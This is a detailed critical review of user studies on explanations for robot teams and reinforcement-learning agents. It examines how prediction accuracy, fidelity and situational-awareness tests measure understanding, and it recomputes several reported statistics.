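Boggess and colleagues tested the answers on 21 people with an average age of 24, in a search-and-rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks. For comparison, they applied Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and merged the results into one list of conditions, all presented as certain. Participants answered two questions of each type with each method.

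| Question type | t (20 degrees of freedom) | d |
|---|---|---|
| When | 9.65 | 2.16 |
| Why not | 13.23 | 2.96 |
| What | 12.05 | 2.69 |

All three differences were significant (p ≤ 0.01), and the values of t imply an average gain of at least 0.8 to 0.9 questions out of 2 for each type (calculated here). The effect sizes are based on per-person differences, so a small gain could produce a large d if it were nearly the same for everyone. But with only two questions per type and no partial credit, each person's gain has to be a whole number, so a small average gain would vary too much between people to produce values this large. Boggess and colleagues show the average scores only in a chart, but the gain across all six questions must have been at least 2.6.

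The "may" conditions might explain the advantage over the comparison method, and the sample "what" question supports this. Participants read that after robot 2 checks the stairs, the team will next rescue the victim and remove the obstacle, and may also fight the fire. They then had to select every task that *could* come next. The comparison method leaves out uncertain tasks, so its readers would have had no reason to select the fire.

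The sample "why not" question suggests that the word "may" does not account for the benefit. Its list of possible requirements is empty, so nothing in it depends on "may", yet "why not" questions had the largest effect. The comparison method had other weaknesses, because merging separate answers can leave out conditions that robots share and include ones irrelevant to the task. To measure the effect of "may", the researchers would need to remove only the uncertain conditions from their own explanations.

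Participants rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales, with r between about 0.4 and 0.5. After a Bonferroni correction (calculated here from the Z values), five of the seven differences would remain significant. Trust would narrowly miss the threshold, and actionability would miss it by slightly more. The uncertain conditions did not make people slower. Boggess and colleagues conclude that participants could interpret the richer information efficiently. This is plausible for four tasks, but the study provides little evidence that it holds for a list of 153 conditions.

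### What a group without explanations would add

In the 2022, 2023 and 2025 experiments, participants in both conditions received an explanation, so no group saw only the map or the plans.

Chance scores are a poor substitute for a group without explanations, because people can work out a good deal from a map. In the 2022 sample "what" question, robot III is not near the victim, and participants choose among waiting, moving, rescuing the victim, fighting a fire, removing an obstacle and "I don't know". Many would correctly choose moving without any explanation. A group without explanations might therefore have scored above the 2.3 of 6 that people scored with unfiltered answers. That would mean that the unfiltered answers made people's predictions worse, and that the filtered answers add less than the 2.9 questions by which they beat the unfiltered ones.

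The most informative control group would read the rules of the task, including which jobs require a partner, but no explanation of the team's behaviour. If this group scored close to 5.2, the filtered explanations would mostly be teaching the rules, but if it scored much lower, they would be conveying something about how this particular team behaves. This matters in practice because an operator who works with the same robots every day will know the rules but may not know how a newly trained team behaves.

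Participants also never chose what to ask. The researchers selected the questions in advance and showed each person an answer relevant to the prediction they had to make. In 2023 they did this so that everyone would see the same explanations. An operator would have to notice that something was unclear, write a question in a form the program accepts and wait for the answer. The wait was 89.8 seconds for a five-robot rescue team and a plan with three failures. An operator who wrongly expects the aerial robot to manage alone has no reason to ask, "When does the aerial robot rescue the victim?"

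## What a correct prediction shows about understanding

People can correctly predict a robot team's behavior in several ways, some of which require no understanding of the robots. So although people who read the better explanations in the robot-team experiments answered far more questions correctly, they may not have understood the team.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two ways to test simulatability, or how well a person can predict what a system will do. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and works out what would have to change for the model to produce a different one.

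For the search-and-rescue team, a forward question would be "What will the aerial robot do next on this map?" A counterfactual question would be "What would have to change on this map for the aerial robot to rescue the victim?" Collecting and checking people's own ideas for changes is a lot of work, so Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, supplied the change themselves and asked people to predict the new output. The "why not" questions in the 2022 robot-team trials have much the same form.

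An explanation may suit one kind of question better than the other. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) tests this with simulated human readers. For forward questions without time pressure, explanations that closely matched the model being explained did as well as sparse ones, which mention only a few features. Under time pressure, the sparse ones did best. For counterfactual questions, the best explanations were robust, which usually means they change little when the input changes slightly.

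### From predicting to understanding

Hase and Bansal value simulatability because they think it indicates that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. People who correctly predict a system in new situations have a working idea of what its behaviour depends on.
2. If they predict better after reading an explanation, they got that idea from the explanation.
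3. Having such an idea is a large part of understanding the system.

A correct prediction doesn't show that someone understands the agent if they could have succeeded by luck, by reading the answer off the screen, by repeating what they had seen before, or by assuming that the agent would do the sensible thing. Luck is the easiest to deal with, since researchers can usually calculate how many answers a guesser would get right. They have to design the test to rule out the others.

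To support the second premise, a study has to compare people who read an explanation with people who had none, or with the same people before they read it. The robot-team trials made neither comparison.

The third premise is harder to test. Suppose one observer has noticed that ground robot 2 always helps with the rescue, while another knows that the aerial robot waits for whichever ground robot arrives first. On ordinary runs, they make the same predictions. If ground robot 2 breaks down, only the second observer can still predict what will happen. The first observer seems to understand something about the team, but less than the second. A correct prediction is therefore better evidence of understanding when someone with a mistaken or shallow idea of the agents would have got it wrong.

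### When the answer is on the screen

Participants in the robot-team trials could look at the explanation while they answered, so some questions required little prediction. In one sample item from 2022, Boggess and colleagues showed a map and the sentence "Robot III is most likely to move when it does not detect victim A." They then asked what robot III most likely does on that map, and one of the six options was "Move". A participant who had no idea how the team works could answer correctly by checking that robot III was not next to the victim and picking the same word from the list.

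The sample "when" item takes more work, because the participant has to apply a rule with two alternatives to the positions of three robots. In the 2023 trials, people had to compare a new plan with two corrections to an old one. Both tasks still involve applying a text, but a person who can do them has at least understood how the conditions combine.

The wording of the 2022 questions adds to the problem. The sample questions about written explanations begin "Based on the explanation", and participants could earn a bonus for correct answers based on the explanations. Taken literally, these questions are about what follows from the text, which can differ from what the robots do when the text is one of the misleading unfiltered answers. Boggess and colleagues don't specify which answer they counted as correct. The low scores with unfiltered answers suggest that it was the robots' actual behaviour,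 in which case some participants may have lost points for following the instructions.

Other researchers deliberately ask people to work only from the explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) examines language models that explain their own answers to questions such as whether a monkey would outlive a human on average. Annotators judge whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, implies an answer to a related question. The study excludes related questions for which they find no implied answer. Simulation precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matches the model's actual one. Restricting annotators to the text reduces disagreement between them, since they would otherwise reason in their own ways, and it is a reasonable way to measure an explanation. But the annotators' task is mainly careful reading, so a high score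 is not evidence that they could predict the model without the text in front of them.

### Testing people without the explanation

Researchers can rule out that people are just reading the answers in the explanations by explaining some cases and testing people on others. The studies that do this most clearly involve single agents or classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), so their results apply to agent teams only by analogy.

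Hase and Bansal used two classifiers, one that judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive and one that judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They collected 2,166 answers from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. They couldn't look at the examples or explanations while predicting. Hase and Bansal ensured that the model was right half the time, so a participant who always gave the true answer would score 50%.

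In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation stayed in view, but it was about the original input, so it didn't contain the answer.

Before seeing explanations, participants got 69.7% right on the forward test and 63.1% on the counterfactual test. The table shows how much these scores changed afterwards, in percentage points.

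| Explanation | What participants saw | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Five influential features and their weights | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that makes the same output very likely | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | A similar example and its important features | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | Edits that would flip the output | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | A combination of all four | −2.1 | +7.4 |

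Only the 9.5-point gain was significant (p = 0.032). When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of data, the only significant result was an 11.3-point gain for LIME on the income data (p = 0.014). Each grouping involved ten comparisons, and neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction (calculated here). But the table's 95% confidence intervals extended about 8 to 12 points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

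The average change was 0.2 points on the forward test and 6.1 on the counterfactual test (calculated here from the table). Explanations may help more with counterfactual questions, or the difference may arise because only that test let people look at the explanation while answering. Some participants complained that it was hard to remember what they had learned for the forward test, and Hase and Bansal suggest that the prototype explanations may help only when people see them next to the input. This design can't separate the two possibilities.

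No group studied the examples twice without explanations, so practice could have raised the second scores. The forward average barely moved, which makes a large practice effect unlikely unless the explanations lowered scores enough to cancel it out. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same comparison to language models. A predictor forecasts a model's answer to a changed question, first without an explanation and then with one.

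In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) tested how well people could predict agents that had learned to shoot a dragon in a 5 × 5 grid. For each of two agents, participants saw its action in ten situations, each shown with two altered versions in which it would have acted differently. They then predicted its actions in ten other situations without any explanation. The 63 people whose altered situations came from the new method got 76.2% right, compared with 70.9% for the 58 whose altered situations came from an older method (p = 0.0185, one-tailed). That is about one more correct answer out of 20 (calculated here). Participants in the 2022 robot-team study answered 2.9 more questions out of 6 correctly with the explanation in view, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole contrast to whether people could see the explanation while predicting.

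Gajcin and Dusparic also asked participants which of two agents was better for keeping costs low and which was better for finishing quickly, a question related to the third premise. One agent went around walls to save costs, while the other chopped through them to finish sooner. Participants chose correctly 53.2% of the time after the new explanations and 58.6% after the older ones. Guessing would give 50%, and neither score is clearly above that (calculated here, treating the answers as independent). So people who could predict about three quarters of the agents' actions had trouble identifying the agents' priorities. Both agents probably act the same way in many situations, such as shooting when they have a clear line to the dragon, so people can predict well by learning only what the agents have in common.

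A change of starting point exposed a more serious misunderstanding in a study by Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. Their agent had learned to reach a goal from one of four connected rooms. Participants watched ten videos of it and then saw it start in a different room, where it usually failed. They had to pick its actual behaviour from three possible continuations. There were ten people per group:

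- People who had watched ordinary runs chose correctly 4% of the time.
- People who had watched runs containing the moments when the agent was most certain of its action chose correctly 15% of the time.
- People who had watched runs starting from places all over the grid chose correctly 36% of the time.

Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The first two groups did so much worse that the videos must have misled them. Their videos all began in the room where the agent did well, and one of the wrong continuations showed an agent that always succeeds. Frost and colleagues observed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. The same people might have done well if the test had taken place in the familiar room. The third group did no better than guessing, even though some of its videos showed the agent in the part of the grid used for the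 test.

In a second task, participants only had to predict whether the agent would reach the goal. The three groups scored between 63% and 69%, with no significant difference between them.

### When reading is the skill that matters

It is reasonable to let people read the explanation during the test, because someone who supervises robots will often have it on the screen and need only find the right line and apply it to the current situation. Taking the explanation away would test their memory for something they don't need to remember. This is clearest for status explanations. A message that an agent is about to pick up an onion is meant to reveal its next action. Gyevnar and Towers similarly point out that next-action tests rule out any explanation that includes the next action, even though some explanations need to include it.

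The time people have to read an explanation also matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a patient's bedside with scientific work, where a person may be willing to spend hours on an explanation. An untimed survey is closer to scientific work, so its results may not apply to an operator who has a few seconds to read the explanation.

I find the reply convincing, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that people can use an explanation in the situations it covers.

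One of Hase and Bansal's film reviews shows what happens when an explanation does not cover the case being predicted. The classifier rated the review positive, and the Anchor explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The edited review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied, and even a careful reader could not have used it to tell whether the rating would change. The rating did change, and only 7 of 13 answers across all the methods were correct. An operator would have the same problem if a robot broke down and the explanation covered only runs in which every robot worked.

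### Predicting from behaviour or from the goal

Even when people answer without the explanation, they may be relying on something else, such as having watched the agent. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a condition without explanations, which shows how well people predict after only watching the agents. The 90 participants watched short clips of agents in three scenarios built with the strategy game StarCraft II. In the two conditions with explanations, they could also ask their own "why" and "why not" questions, which participants in the robot-team trials could not do. Causal explanations linked an action to the agent's goals. Distal explanations added a later action that the current one makes possible, such as attacking after training soldiers. Participants then watched new clips and were asked to predict the agent's action, choosing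 one of three actions or "I don't know".

| Scenario | Watching only | Causal explanations | Distal explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an enemy base | 38% | 50% or 53% (the paper gives both) | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with a person | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Guessing among the three actions would be correct 33% of the time. In the rescue scenario, people who had only watched the agent scored almost twice that, and the paper acknowledges that common sense may have helped. The 80% score of people given distal explanations therefore overstates what they learned from the explanations. Their 18-point lead over people who only watched is a better estimate. In t-tests, distal explanations were significantly better than watching alone in all three scenarios, while causal explanations were not significantly better in any.

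The largest gain, 35 points, was in the scenario closest to teamwork, where one agent and one person build something together. Participants in that scenario chose their own next action, so the result suggests that distal explanations help people support an agent but doesn't measure how well people predict it.

People can also predict an agent from its goal, by asking what they would do in its place. This works as long as the agent is competent and they are right about its goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can work out an agent's goal in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. For each question, 100 participants saw a situation and an explanation and chose one of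 the four goals.

| What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent's behaviour in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| A description and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A sentence giving the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants who read the sentence giving the next action could have predicted that action perfectly, yet they identified the goal hardly more often than chance. However, they saw only one action per question. Someone who could predict a long series of actions would presumably have a better idea of the goal, which may be why the video worked best.

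A score on a goal test can mislead too. With the reward chart, participants identified the goal of losing a life 50.5% of the time, because it was the only goal with negative rewards. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals (calculated here). With the next-action sentence, they were right 46.5% of the time when the goal was survival. But they chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers, and choosing it that often regardless of the agent's goal would have made them right 36% of the time on those questions (calculated here). Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe that an agent was trying to survive or eat dots.

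The debugging measures that Gyevnar and Towers list have practical drawbacks. A goal test requires several trained agents with different reward functions. Sub-goals are more informative in long tasks, but they have no agreed definition, so researchers may have to label them by hand. The reading problem also affects counterfactual tests, because an explanation of what would change an agent's action often contains the answer.

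Among their teaming measures, the number of conflicts is closer to a prediction test than the final score is, because avoiding conflicts often requires people to anticipate their teammates. But conflicts are difficult to measure, and a person can also avoid them by staying out of the way and doing very little.

### Scoring predictions about a whole team

With several agents, researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. Suppose a person predicts each of four robots correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the person gets all four right in only 66% of situations (0.9⁴). For the simulated warehouse with 19 robots, the figure would be 14% (both calculated here).

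Errors may not be independent, and the average accuracy per robot doesn't show how they are distributed. Suppose a person makes one prediction about each of four robots in ten situations, and 36 of the 40 predictions are correct. The person predicts the whole team correctly in nine situations if all four errors fall in the same one, but in only six if each error falls in a different one. The average is 90% in both cases. It is also 90% if all four errors are about the same robot, which would be a serious problem if the aerial robot needed that robot for the rescue.

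In a cooperative team, prediction errors will probably cluster. Someone who doesn't know that the aerial robot needs a partner is likely to be wrong about both robots, which would bring the joint score closer to 90% than to 66%.

Joint scores also have drawbacks. A person who is right about three of the four robots gets the same score as one who is wrong about all four. With three possible actions per robot, guessing is right 33% of the time for one robot but only about 1% of the time for all four (calculated here). Someone who only needs to know whether a rescue will happen may need to predict just two of the robots. At 90% accuracy for each, they would get both right 81% of the time if the errors were independent.

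The 2022 sample items from Boggess and colleagues mix these ways of scoring. One item is about which robots are required to remove an obstacle. Anyone who chose only robot I when the answer was robots I and II got no credit, despite being right about robots I and III. The "why not" item is also about two robots, but a single "yes" or "no" covers both. The "when" and "what" items are about one robot. The average of 5.2 correct answers out of 6 therefore measures neither accuracy per robot nor how often people would predict the whole team correctly.

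## Whether an accurate explanation is an understood one

Researchers can check an explanation against the agents without asking anyone to read it. The usual measure is fidelity, or how often the agents do what the explanation leads a reader to expect. The evidence suggests that high fidelity doesn't mean people understand the agents.

### How to calculate fidelity

A researcher draws situations from a stated distribution, works out which action the explanation predicts in each, and compares it with the agent's action:

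fidelity = situations in which the two actions match ÷ all situations drawn

If the agent chooses partly at random, the researcher must also decide whether to compare the prediction with the agent's most probable action or with the action it took.

For a team, joint fidelity counts a situation as a match only if the explanation is right about every agent. Like the accuracy of people's predictions about a team, it depends on whether the errors about different agents fall in the same situations. If an explanation is right 95% of the time about each of four agents, joint fidelity is 81% when the errors are independent, but it can range from 80% to 95% depending on how much they overlap. For the simulated warehouse with 19 robots, with the same accuracy for each robot, the range would be 5% to 95% (calculated here).

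The choice of situations can change the score just as much. Suppose an explanation is that the aerial robot flies to the victim and carries out the rescue on arrival. This is wrong whenever no ground robot has arrived yet. If that happens in 2% of situations in ordinary runs, fidelity is 98%. But an operator may look at the explanation mainly when a ground robot is late. If no ground robot has arrived in half of the situations where the operator looks at it, fidelity in those situations is 50%. A score also means little unless it is compared with the score of a trivial explanation, because "the aerial robot always moves" would score 90% if the robot moves in 90% of situations.

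The distribution of situations also matters when researchers train a decision tree to imitate an agent. If the tree learns only from situations that the agent reaches, one mistake may lead it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more mistakes. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore also trained their tree on situations reached by following the tree. Errors also accumulate when people use a tree to predict several steps ahead. With 95% fidelity at each step and independent errors, someone who reads the tree perfectly would get ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time (our calculation).

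Some explanations make no prediction in many situations. The 2022 task chart, for example, covers only the most probable path. A researcher can count the uncovered situations as errors or leave them out. Leaving them out makes a narrow explanation look better than it is, unless the researcher also reports how many situations it covers.

### What "sound", "correct" and "complete" guarantee

The robot-team papers offer formal guarantees, which are different from a fidelity score. Two of the words also change meaning between papers.

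| Term | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (2022) | Every transition in the program's record of the team matches at least one decision the robots made | Behaviour that never came up during recording |
| Correct (2023) | The explanation gives the cause of at least one failure in a proposed plan | Any other failures in the plan |
| Complete (2023) | It gives the causes of all the failures in that plan | How the team would handle other plans |
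| Correct (2025) | No path through the diagram reverses the order of a robot's tasks in one recorded run | Whether the order was necessary |
| Complete (2025) | Each robot's whole task sequence in that run appears along some path | All other runs |

None of these is the "completeness" that participants rated, which was whether an explanation gave them all the information they needed.

A sound record contains only transitions that occurred, but it can still contain sequences that never did. The program's descriptions leave out the robots' exact positions, so different situations can share a description. Suppose the team goes from description A to B in one run, and from B to C in another. The record then contains a path from A through B to C, although no run followed it and the robots may never do so. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues called the task chart sound because it comes from a sound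 record. Each step in the chart is sound, but the sequence as a whole may not be.

*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* appears to have the same gap. Its proof that the program is always right when it calls a plan possible relies on the inference that if each transition occurred, some run contains them all. When the program calls a plan impossible, the paper claims only that this is true "with high probability" after enough extra sampling, and it gives no figure. Its computational tests used ten extra runs of at most 50 steps each. Even a plan that never appears in 100 independent runs could have about a 3% chance of occurring in any given run (the upper 95% confidence limit, calculated here).

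The 2025 guarantees cover a single recorded run, and the next run may produce a different diagram. The arrows may also show an order that came about by chance. If a robot happened to fight the fire before it went to the obstacle, the diagram contains an arrow from the fire to the obstacle, even if the robot could have done the two tasks in the other order.

### The same behaviour in a more readable form

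The 2022 chart and animation showed the same path, but participants answered twice as many questions correctly with the chart, a difference that a fidelity score could not have revealed.

An accurate explanation may also be hard to use because of its size. In a computational test without participants, Boggess and colleagues counted the nodes (the boxes in a graph) in their Hasse diagram and in separate graphs for the robots. For a team of nine robots with seven tasks, the diagram had 8 nodes and the separate graphs had 534 in total. For the warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the diagram had 20 nodes and the separate graphs had 1,274.

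Each diagram covers one run, while the separate graphs cover 100, so their sizes are not directly comparable. The diagrams for all 100 runs of the search-and-rescue team would have about 800 nodes in total (calculated here), more than the graphs they are supposed to simplify. In all four test environments, the diagram had one node for each task plus one for the start, so its size hardly depends on how varied the team's behaviour is. Much of the reduction in size therefore comes from leaving out other runs. A reader will find 8 nodes easier to follow than 534, but those 8 nodes may not describe the team's next run.

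### People checking exact rules

If fidelity were enough, people should do well with a description that contains no errors. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times. An invented example in plain English is "stay away from the red players at every step up to step 30, and reach the flag at some step before then." The robots may carry out any plan that satisfies the rules, and no others. The rules don't single out one action, so the fidelity formula doesn't apply directly, but they can't misdescribe what the robots are permitted to do.

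The 62 participants saw a starting position in a capture-the-flag game on a grid, together with a specification for the blue team. They had to choose among three answers:

- the specification is valid, because every permitted plan wins
- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it
- it is invalid, because it permits a plan that loses

After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

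Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50% (calculated here). That is higher than the average participant's score and the 33% expected from picking at random among the three answers. Participants did lean towards "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that permitted a losing plan, which is the more dangerous mistake for someone checking a robot. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking after finding one winning plan.

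Participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols are therefore unlikely to be the main problem. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either, although all the specifications were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols). People more familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such languages, did somewhat better (rank correlation 0.28). But the 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were highly confident, and they were not significantly less confident when they were wrong.

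In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by making them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group answered without drawing anything. The other two had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program also checked whether each route obeyed the rules. Average accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

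With about 18 people per group, the study would probably have missed a benefit smaller than about 14 percentage points (calculated here from the overall spread, assuming equal groups). The scoring may also have hidden some benefit. People in the group with automatic checks could give up after three failed routes and guess, but Hurley and colleagues counted those guesses as wrong even when correct. The exercise also had a weakness, because three winning routes don't prove that every permitted route wins.

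These tasks are harder than most prediction questions, since participants had to consider every permitted plan. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed earlier data from students and researchers who knew a related logic and judged whether one given sequence of events satisfied a specification. This group did better than the 2023 participants, but had more training and only two answers to choose from. The low scores therefore show that people can have a fully accurate description and still miss that it allows the robot to fail, but not that they would fail to predict a robot's next action from exact rules.

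Few researchers had checked this before. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

### Explanations that read well but are wrong

Conversely, an explanation can be easy to read but false. Zhang and colleagues used language models to explain the actions of two agents, a medic and an engineer, who search 20 rooms for victims, some of whom are buried under rubble. Their method gives the language model the conditions that the decision tree that imitates the agent checked to reach the action. A comparison method gives it examples of the agent's past situations and actions.

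The difference was clearest when an engineer's move could have two reasons, such as heading east either to clear rubble or to explore a new room. In one test, the engineer and the medic had a policy of exploring every room first. A domain expert checked 20 GPT-4 explanations per method. The strategy was correctly identified in 90% of the explanations when GPT-4 was given the tree's conditions, but in none when it was given the examples. Those explanations described the agents as trying to clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as possible, which a reader would have little reason to doubt because it is a sensible guess about a rescue team.

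Zhang and colleagues then had the language model predict the agents' next actions from its own explanations. When agents that prioritized rescue were one step from their goal, the explanations based on the tree were right about the strategy and goal every time, but only 40% of the predictions made from them were correct. The explanations based on examples were right about the strategy and goal 75% of the time, and 75% of the predictions made from them were correct. The tree's conditions explained the current action, which was about to achieve the goal, and contained little about what came afterwards.

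Predictions could also be right for the wrong reason. When the agents followed a fixed route and ignored both rubble and victims, explanations from examples identified this strategy only 5% of the time. Yet 60% or 65% of the predictions were correct (the paper gives both figures), because the model had detected that the agents kept moving north and south. A test that compared only predicted and actual actions would have scored these explanations fairly well.

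Twenty-nine university students took part in a further study. They watched an agent's movements, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from the two methods above, from a template that put the tree's conditions into sentences, or from a human expert. In separate questions, participants chose the more helpful of two explanations. They also marked anything that seemed factually wrong or illogical.

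People predicted significantly better with the language model's explanations from the tree than with its explanations from examples, with the template or with no explanation. The size of each advantage is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix assign the odds ratios (14.2, 18.1 and 4.0) to different comparisons. For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, an odds ratio of 4.0 means being right 80% of the time, and one of 14.2 means 93% (calculated here). The comparison with no explanation also includes any benefit of thinking about the same question twice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanations from the tree and those from the expert. This is weak evidence that they were equally good, because the test used only 16 cases in which one led to a correct prediction and the other didn't.

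Participants predicted much better with explanations from the tree than with explanations from examples, but they did not significantly prefer them. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation from examples didn't fit the agent's strategy, but had still rated it as equally helpful or better because they thought it could be true of an agent with another policy.

The passages that participants marked as wrong were not significantly related to the content that the language model had invented. The data are too imprecise to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that people cannot reliably detect such content. The odds ratio was 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10 (calculated here from the reported standard error), so people may have been quite good at noticing invented content or no good at all. Since the study doesn't show that people can detect these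 errors, developers shouldn't rely on readers to catch them.

Invented content had no significant effect on prediction accuracy either. Some of it may have concerned details that didn't matter for the next action. For example, a false statement about a distant room would not mislead someone predicting only whether the engineer will go north.

### Using fidelity to find the cause of wrong predictions

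Fidelity is the score a perfect reader would get by relying on the explanation alone, if tested on the same situations used to measure fidelity. Real readers can score higher if they know something else, such as the rules of the task. If people predict 60% of actions correctly from an explanation with 95% fidelity, most of their errors come from reading or applying it, and a better format might help. A better format won't help much if fidelity is only 62%.

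This comparison would help interpret the 2022 query trials, in which people answered only 2.3 of 6 questions correctly from the unfiltered explanations. If a perfect reader would have scored about the same, the explanations misled people who understood them. If a perfect reader would have scored 5 or 6, people failed to understand explanations that contained what they needed.

Developers can also use fidelity to reject false explanations before anyone sees them, which matters if readers don't notice the errors. They have to check the stated reasons separately, because an explanation can predict the right action and give the wrong reason for it. Fidelity also doesn't depend on reading time, so a decision tree has the same fidelity whether its reader has a minute to study it or two seconds.

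## Building a house with an explained robot: novices and experts

Someone who works alongside a robot has only moments to read an explanation of it. Paleja and colleagues ran two experiments on how useful explanations are in that situation. They presented the work at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 and posted it online in 2022. In the viewing experiment, people answered questions about recordings of the Minecraft house-building task. In the building experiment, people did the task with the robot themselves. Every team had one person and one robot, so neither experiment tests whether people can follow several agents at once.

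### The house and the robot

The house has four levels. The paper says it has 89 parts, but the quantities it lists add up to 87. Most are wooden planks and stone blocks, each in two varieties. The rest are stairs, doors, fences and gates, which someone has to craft from wood. Coloured blocks on the ground mark where each part goes.

Only the person can build the house. The robot chops wood, mines stone, crafts planks, sticks and tools, and leaves its spare materials in a shared chest. The person can do these jobs too, so they must decide which to leave to the robot. If both chop birch, they may fill the chest with it and have no stone.

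Paleja and colleagues wrote the robot's policy by hand as small decision trees. The robot uses one tree to guess what the person is doing, such as building or crafting, and a second to choose its next job based on that guess and other facts about the game. It does the job, puts its spare materials in the chest and starts again. The first tree never changes, but the robot has five versions of the second for different phases of the build. In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers adjusted the trees until the robot was very cooperative.

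The trees are the robot's actual policy, so a display of them matches its choices exactly. Any trouble people had with the trees therefore can't come from low fidelity, as it could with a tree that only imitates a neural network. However, a separate rule based on supplies and progress determines when the robot moves on to its next job tree, so someone who knew the current tree perfectly could still fail to predict the switch.

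Both experiments compared three conditions: no explanation, a status phrase such as "Mine Andesite Stone", and the robot's whole current decision tree. Everyone could also see both players' views of the game. The tree's highlighted branch ended in the action named in the status phrase, so the tree gave people all the information in the phrase and more.

### Stopping the game to ask questions

Researchers often measure situational awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. They stop a simulation at a random moment, blank the screen and ask participants factual questions about what was happening. Participants have to answer from memory, so this is a stricter test than the robot-team surveys, where the explanation stayed in view.

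Such interruptions can cause stress and mistakes, so Paleja and colleagues used them only in the viewing experiment. The 48 viewers were aged 18 to 58, averaging 21.69, and received $20 for about an hour. Each viewer watched one recording per condition, in random order, and every recording was stopped five times. The stops came at regular intervals, so viewers could learn when to expect the questions. The standard technique prevents this by using random timing.

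Viewers answered three multiple-choice questions for each level of awareness, drawn from a larger pool. The examples below are reworded.

| Level | Questions in the pool | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | What is the robot doing now? How many pieces of wood are in the chest? |
| Comprehension | 17, all true or false | Can the robot chop birch under its current strategy? Does it consider how much wood is in the chest? |
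| Projection | 6 | What will the robot do next if the person repeats their current action? What has to be true for the robot to mine cobblestone? |

### What the viewers knew

Neither explanation significantly changed perception scores. Comprehension scores differed between the conditions (Friedman's test, χ²(2) = 34.2, p < 0.001). They were higher with the status phrase than with no explanation (p < 0.05), and higher with the tree than with either the phrase (p < 0.05) or no explanation (p < 0.001). Projection scores also differed (F(2, 94) = 4.01, p < 0.05), but the only significant gain was with the tree over no explanation (p < 0.05).

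The type of explanation affected projection much less than comprehension. It accounted for about 8% of the variation among each viewer's three projection scores, and about 36% of the variation among their comprehension scores after those were converted to ranks. Both percentages were calculated here from the test statistics.

Paleja and colleagues conclude from the perception result that seeing both players' views is enough to perceive the situation, but the questions don't really support this. Ten of the twelve in the pool ask for quantities, such as how much stone the robot is carrying or how many planks are on the house, and a status phrase doesn't help with those. Only one asks what the robot is doing, which the phrase states. If the program drew questions evenly, that question came up about once per recording (calculated here). The phrase may have made viewers much better at answering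 it without noticeably changing the average.

Eight of the comprehension questions are about whether the robot can do a certain job under its current strategy, and nine are about whether it takes a certain fact into account. Viewers can answer both kinds by recalling which jobs and conditions appeared in the tree. That knowledge is useful, and viewers had to remember it while watching a game, but they could have it without understanding how the conditions combine.

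Only one of the six questions at the projection level is about the robot's next action. Another is about what the person could do to get the robot to chop wood. The other four are about what has to be true before the robot will do a certain job, and the tree lists those conditions. The paper reports one score for the whole level, so people who saw the tree may have improved on the questions about conditions without getting better at predicting the next action.

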